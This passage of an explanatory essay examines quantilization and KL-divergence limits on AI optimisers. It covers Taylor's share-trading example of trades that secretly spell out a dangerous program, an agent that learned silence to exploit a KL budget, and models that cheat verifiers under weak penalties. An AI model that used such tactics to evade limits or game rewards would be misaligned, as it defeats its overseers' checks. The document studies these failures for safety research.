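Separate quantilization earns a higher average total, 1.875 compared with 1.667. But a quantilizer that chose pairs with q = 1/64 would average 1.882 with the same limit of 64 on harm. Quantilizing each game separately is therefore like choosing a much smaller q for the whole plan, except that the average total is slightly lower.

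Over n moves the factor can reach (1/q)ⁿ:

| Moves | Largest factor for the plan, with q = 0.5 at each move | q at each move that keeps the plan's factor at 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.001 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 0.933 |
| 1,000 | 1.1 × 10³⁰¹ | 0.993 |

With q = 0.993, the agent discards only the worst 0.7% of its options at each move, so any single move is hard to distinguish from an imitator's.

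### A million coin flips

In Taylor's other example, an AI system buys or sells one Google share every minute. The base distribution is a coin flip. Another computer records a 0 for each purchase and a 1 for each sale, and after a million minutes it runs the record as a program. If the system sells in exactly the right minutes, the record is the source code of a dangerous AI.

This can't be detected from any single trade, because each has a base probability of 0.5 and making it certain only doubles that probability. A test for excess surprisal wouldn't detect it either, because if the trades are fair coin flips, every sequence of a million trades has the same surprisal, about 693,147 nats. Yet the probability of one particular million-bit program under the base distribution is only 2^(-1,000,000). A quantilizer that ranked whole plans with q = 0.001 could multiply that by at most 1,000, which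 would still leave it negligible.

Whether a system that quantilizes trade by trade would ever write the program depends on how it ranks the trades. If it ranks them by that minute's profit, its purchases and sales follow the market and could encode a working program only by an extraordinary coincidence. Taylor's intuition was that quantilizing each action separately is usually not dangerous. But a system that ranks each trade by its long-run consequences can choose trades that help write the program. With two equally likely options and q = 0.5, the best half is the better option, so the system always takes whichever it ranks higher and acts as a pure maximiser, even though every trade respects the limit.

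An agent can act one move at a time and still respect a limit on the whole plan if it keeps a running product. After each move, it divides its own probability for that move by the model's and multiplies the product by the result, never letting the product exceed 1/q. With q = 0.001, the trading system could dictate about ten trades, because each one doubles the product and 2¹⁰ is about 1,000. It would have to flip a coin for the rest of the million minutes (almost two years), which is safe but leaves very little room to do anything useful.

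### Harms that add up

A limit on each move is enough if a plan's harm is the sum of separate harms from its moves and earlier moves don't change the situation for later ones. Each move's expected harm, and therefore the total, is then at most 1/q times its base value. In the two-game example, the limit would be 8 instead of 64. If 100 ordinary trades cost an average of $1 each in fees under the base distribution, or $100 in total, a system with q = 0.5 at each trade would pay at most $200 on average.

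Taylor warned that assuming harms add up in this way may be dangerous. The million trades are an example, since all of their harm comes from the pattern they form together. Taylor asked whether a weaker assumption would allow ordinary choices to be quantilized separately while still ruling out writing the program, but did not find one.

The condition about earlier moves also matters. Suppose a human trader either borrows more money or repays everything each day, with equal probability, and the account collapses after ten straight days of borrowing. The trader borrows on all ten days in one ten-day period out of 1,024. An agent that may double the probability of each move can borrow every day and collapse the account every time. The harmful outcome is a single, easily recognised state of the account, not a hidden pattern.

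### Counting visits to states

The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy worked out which limit suits harms of this kind. Kosoy's setting has a finite number of states, and each action leads to the next state with known probabilities. Every state has a penalty of zero or more, and the harm of a history is a weighted average of its states' penalties. The designers don't know the penalties, only that a human reference policy incurs a small penalty on average.

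In the worst case, the entire penalty sits on the one state that the agent visits most often compared with the reference policy. The expected harm can therefore grow by at most

largest value of (agent's frequency of visits to a state) / (reference policy's frequency of visits to that state)

If the agent visits no state more than twice as often as people do, its expected harm is at most twice theirs, whatever the penalties are. The indebted trader's account could then collapse in at most one period out of 512.

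Kosoy's version of a quantilizer maximises its expected score minus a multiple of this ratio. If later rewards are discounted at a constant rate, some optimal policy depends only on the current state, and a computer can find it in polynomial time. So quantilizing over states is not fundamentally harder than ordinary optimisation.

But the description of a state has to include everything the harm depends on. For the million trades, it would have to include the record on the other computer. Each history of trades would then lead to a different state, so limiting visits to states would be the same as limiting whole plans. A polynomial-time method is also little help when there are 2^1,000,000 states.

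Simulations support the distinction between moves and states. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) trained a system to give insulin to simulated diabetes patients. Its score rewarded saving money on insulin, but the true goal was the patients' health. One policy gave only slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step, but it left the patients' glucose levels far outside the healthy range.

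Here is how several kinds of training did on the true measure, where higher is better:

| Training on the insulin task | True score, in thousands |
|---|---|
| No limit on departures from the base policy | −599.0 |
| KL penalty on each move | −73.4 |
| Base policy, without further training | −72.6 |
| KL penalty on visits to states and the actions taken there | −48.9 |
| Training directly on the true measure | −43.4 |

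The penalty on moves prevented a disaster but did not improve on the base policy, while the penalty on visits achieved most of the possible gain. In a traffic simulation the two penalties did about equally well, so the advantage depends on how much small changes accumulate. Laidlaw and colleagues also proved that, in general, almost no limit on the probabilities of moves can guarantee good performance on the true measure. They compared the penalties at the best strength found for each, judged by the true measure, which designers of a real system would not have.

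A later test was less encouraging. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) compared three policies in each of four small grid worlds: a cautious policy, one that exploited a flaw in the score, and one trained on the true goal. It then tested whether any strength of penalty on visits would rank the third policy above the other two. With one way of turning learned values into actions, such a strength existed in no training run in three of the worlds and in every run in the fourth. With another, it existed in at most 60% of runs in any world. Good and harmful new policies both visit states that the cautious one rarely reaches, so the frequency of visits doesn't distinguish them.

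### How KL divergence adds up

Developers of language models have mostly penalised KL divergence instead of capping ratios. In the usual arrangement, described in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the training program scores each answer once, at the end, and subtracts a penalty at each token. The penalty is proportional to the difference between the trained model's log-probability for that token and a reference model's.

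These differences add up over the answer. An average of 0.05 nats per token comes to 50 nats over 1,000 tokens. With a difference that large, a model could be certain to give an answer from a class to which the reference model assigns a probability of about one in 5 × 10²¹. The average per token is therefore a poor measure of how far whole answers have departed from the reference model.

As noted earlier, a KL limit is weaker than a cap on the ratio, even when it applies to the total. Suppose an agent raises the probability of some event from p to α and otherwise behaves like the base distribution. Its divergence is

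α × ln(α/p) + (1 − α) × ln((1 − α)/(1 − p))

The table compares a budget of 10 nats with a quantilizer whose 1/q is e¹⁰, or about 22,000. That quantilizer never uses more than 10 nats.

| Base probability of the event | Highest probability with 10 nats | Highest probability under the quantilizer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 in a million | 76% | 2.2% |
| 1 in a billion | 52% | 1 in 45,000 |
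| 1 in a trillion | 39% | 1 in 45 million |
| 1 in 10³⁰ | 15% | 1 in 4.5 × 10²⁵ |

When an event's probability under the human model drops from one in a million to one in a trillion, the quantilizer's limit falls by a factor of a million, but the limit under the KL budget only halves. The divergence depends on the logarithm of the probability ratio, so an extremely rare event uses only a few times as much of the budget as a fairly rare one.

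This can matter even when the total divergence allowed is very small. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, studied scores with heavy-tailed errors, in which extreme values are rare but become rarer only slowly. Suppose the base model has a chance of 1/t² of earning a score above t through some error. Its chance of scoring above a million is then one in a trillion. An agent that raises this chance to one in 10,000 adds at least 100 to its average score and diverges from the base model by about 0.0017 nats. For scores above a billion, raising the chance to one in ten million adds the same 100 with a divergence of about 0.0000024 nats. By aiming for ever rarer errors, the agent can keep the gain while its divergence shrinks towards zero, and its answers need not improve. With a cap of 1,000 on the ratio, the agent could raise the one-in-a-trillion chance only to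 one in a billion.

Kwa and colleagues did not find this problem in the two open reward models they tested. The scores looked light-tailed, meaning that extreme values quickly became rare. They also searched for inputs that one of the models rated very highly. An agent that used the best of these 1% of the time would incur 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise its average score by about 0.026. The KL penalty leads to good results if the errors are light-tailed and unrelated to true quality, although Kwa and colleagues doubt that they are unrelated in practice. Since the theorem covers any heavy-tailed score, limiting KL divergence over states instead of moves would not remove the weakness.

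Laidlaw and colleagues prefer a measure called chi-squared divergence, which is the agent's average ratio minus one. It averages the ratio rather than its logarithm, so very large ratios increase it much more than they increase KL divergence. If the average ratio is capped at e¹⁰, an agent can raise the probability of a one-in-a-million event to about 15%, compared with 2.2% for the quantilizer and 76% under the KL budget. In their language-model experiment, the best chi-squared penalty led to a true score of 16.94 and the best KL penalty to 16.81, from a base of 16.37. The difference between the two penalties is smaller than the variation between runs with the KL penalty.

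Limiting total variation distance works less well than limiting KL divergence. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the agent and the base distribution give to any set of plans. Cohen and colleagues point out that limiting this distance gives poor protection even if the imitation is perfect. If the limit is 1%, an agent can carry out a catastrophic plan 1% of the time, even though no person would ever do so. Any finite KL limit would rule that plan out.

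### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues' experiment, in which an agent playing a teacher learned to say nothing, also shows how an agent can use a KL budget. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens, and every student reply, even an empty one, earned a separate reward, so shorter replies left room for more rewards.

The researchers first tried the usual fixed penalty per token but could not make it work. Once the agent found a high-scoring strategy, the reward outweighed the penalty, and a penalty large enough to prevent this stopped the agent from learning anything. They therefore gave each agent a total budget for the conversation. After every token, the budget fell by the logarithm of the ratio of the agent's probability for that token to Mixtral's.

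The agents used much of their budget on the first few replies, because an empty reply from a teacher is unlikely at the start of a conversation. After several empty replies, Mixtral predicts more of them, so continuing uses almost none of the budget. The agents with 20 nats also used some of their budget to switch once from double to single line spacing, which made room for more replies. The agents with 10 nats did not have enough budget to do that or to make sure that every reply was empty.

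Cohen and colleagues then doubled the length of the conversations without changing the budgets, which halved the divergence per token. The share of empty replies stayed about the same with a budget of 10 nats and rose with 20, because more of the conversation came after the switch to silence. The lower divergence per token therefore did not make the agents behave more like Mixtral. The researchers advise developers to watch the total divergence rather than the average per token.

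Larger budgets made the teaching worse. GPT-3.5-turbo rated the original model better than the 10-nat agents in 84.7% of comparisons, and the 10-nat agents better than the 20-nat agents in 82.3%. It also rated the original model more complex or unpredictable than the 20-nat agents in 96.0%.

Cohen and colleagues doubt that real teachers keep silent in even one in 22,000 conversations, and infer that Mixtral overestimates how often they do. But 10 nats correspond to one in 22,000 only for something the agent does in every conversation. If the agent does it in only half of its conversations, 10 nats allow a base probability as low as one in two billion. For the 20-nat agents, which adopted silence more fully, the base probability could be as low as one in 485 million even if they were silent every time, and it is much harder to be sure that real teachers are silent less often than that. The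 argument is therefore strongest for whatever degree of silence the 10-nat agents showed consistently.

The experiment was also small, with one language model, one scorer and six agents. The researchers had discarded a seventh agent that earned much less reward than the others. A scorer that gave empty replies zero would have removed this particular incentive. The experiment does show that an agent can depart from the base model once to enter an unusual pattern, then stay in it by following the base model's own predictions.

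An agent with a budget for its whole lifetime can also imitate people closely for months, which uses none of the budget, and then use all of it at once in a situation the base model has never encountered. A limit on each move would prevent this sudden change but allow a gradual one.

### What language-model training limits now

Many developers have dropped the KL penalty towards a purely predictive model, especially when they train language models on problems whose answers a program can check. Cohen and colleagues' 2024 description of all cutting-edge language models as agents with this penalty is therefore out of date.

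*100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce that reasoning model, lists several projects that left out the penalty for moving away from the starting model, including DAPO, Dr. GRPO and MiMo, and two that kept it, Light-R1 and Logic-RL. The Skywork-OR1 project compared training with and without the penalty and found that it held the model so close to its starting point that its score on a mathematics contest stopped improving. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open language model, describes removing the penalty as common practice and reports that doing so did not lead to over-optimisation or instability.

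These findings are about test scores and training stability. A harmful behaviour that became 1,000 times as common, from one answer in a billion to one in a million, would not show up in either.

Where developers do keep a penalty, its strength matters a great deal. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) derives the distribution that a KL penalty leads to if training succeeds completely:

trained probability = reference probability × e^(reward/β) / Z

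Here β is the strength of the penalty, and Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no answer can become more than e^(1/β) times as likely. The penalty therefore does imply a cap on the ratio for whole answers, but the cap can be enormous. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) uses strengths of 0.04 and 0.001 in different experiments. Applied to whole answers with a fixed reference model, these would allow factors of about 7 × 10¹⁰ and 10⁴³⁴.

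Under the same formula, answers that earn the same reward keep their relative odds. Suppose a model solves a problem properly 1% of the time and fools the checking program 0.1% of the time. If the program accepts nearly all the model's answers after training, the model will cheat about 9% of the time, with a total divergence of only 4.5 nats. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) states more generally that a KL penalty limits the size of a change and not its direction. The derivation treats each problem separately, but in a real network, training on one problem also changes the answers to others, which can make cheating more or less common.

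The reference model is often not a human-imitation model either. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, it is often a model already trained further on example answers. In some experiments in *Target Policy Optimization*, it is the recent version of the model that generated the current batch of answers. The penalty there is meant to keep training stable, and without it one standard method got worse over time when rewards were sparse. Many small updates, each keeping the model close to its previous version, can still take it far from where it started.

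*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) keeps a KL penalty and corrects how the training program estimates it. It also ignores unsuccessful answers when the model has moved too far from the version that produced them. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training separate expert models for areas such as mathematics and coding, then training a single model to minimise its KL divergence from those experts. The experts have already been trained with reinforcement learning, so staying close to them is not evidence that the model stays close to human behaviour.

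Many training methods also clip the probability ratio for each token, which removes the incentive to push it outside a set range in one update. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) shows that DAPO kept this clipping when it dropped the KL penalty. But the clipping compares the model with its own recent version, so the range resets with every batch. If each update could make a token 1.2 times as likely, 50 updates could make it about 9,100 times as likely. Within a single update, making each of 1,000 tokens 1.2 times as likely would make the whole answer about 10⁷⁹ times as likely.

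*EPIC* (2026) proposes clipping the ratio for the entire answer so far. This takes almost no extra computation, because the training program already has the log-probability of every token and only needs to add them up. The share-trading system would need the same kind of running total to respect a limit on its whole plan. However, *EPIC* measures the total relative to the version of the model that generated the answers, so it limits how far each update goes rather than how far the model has moved from human behaviour.
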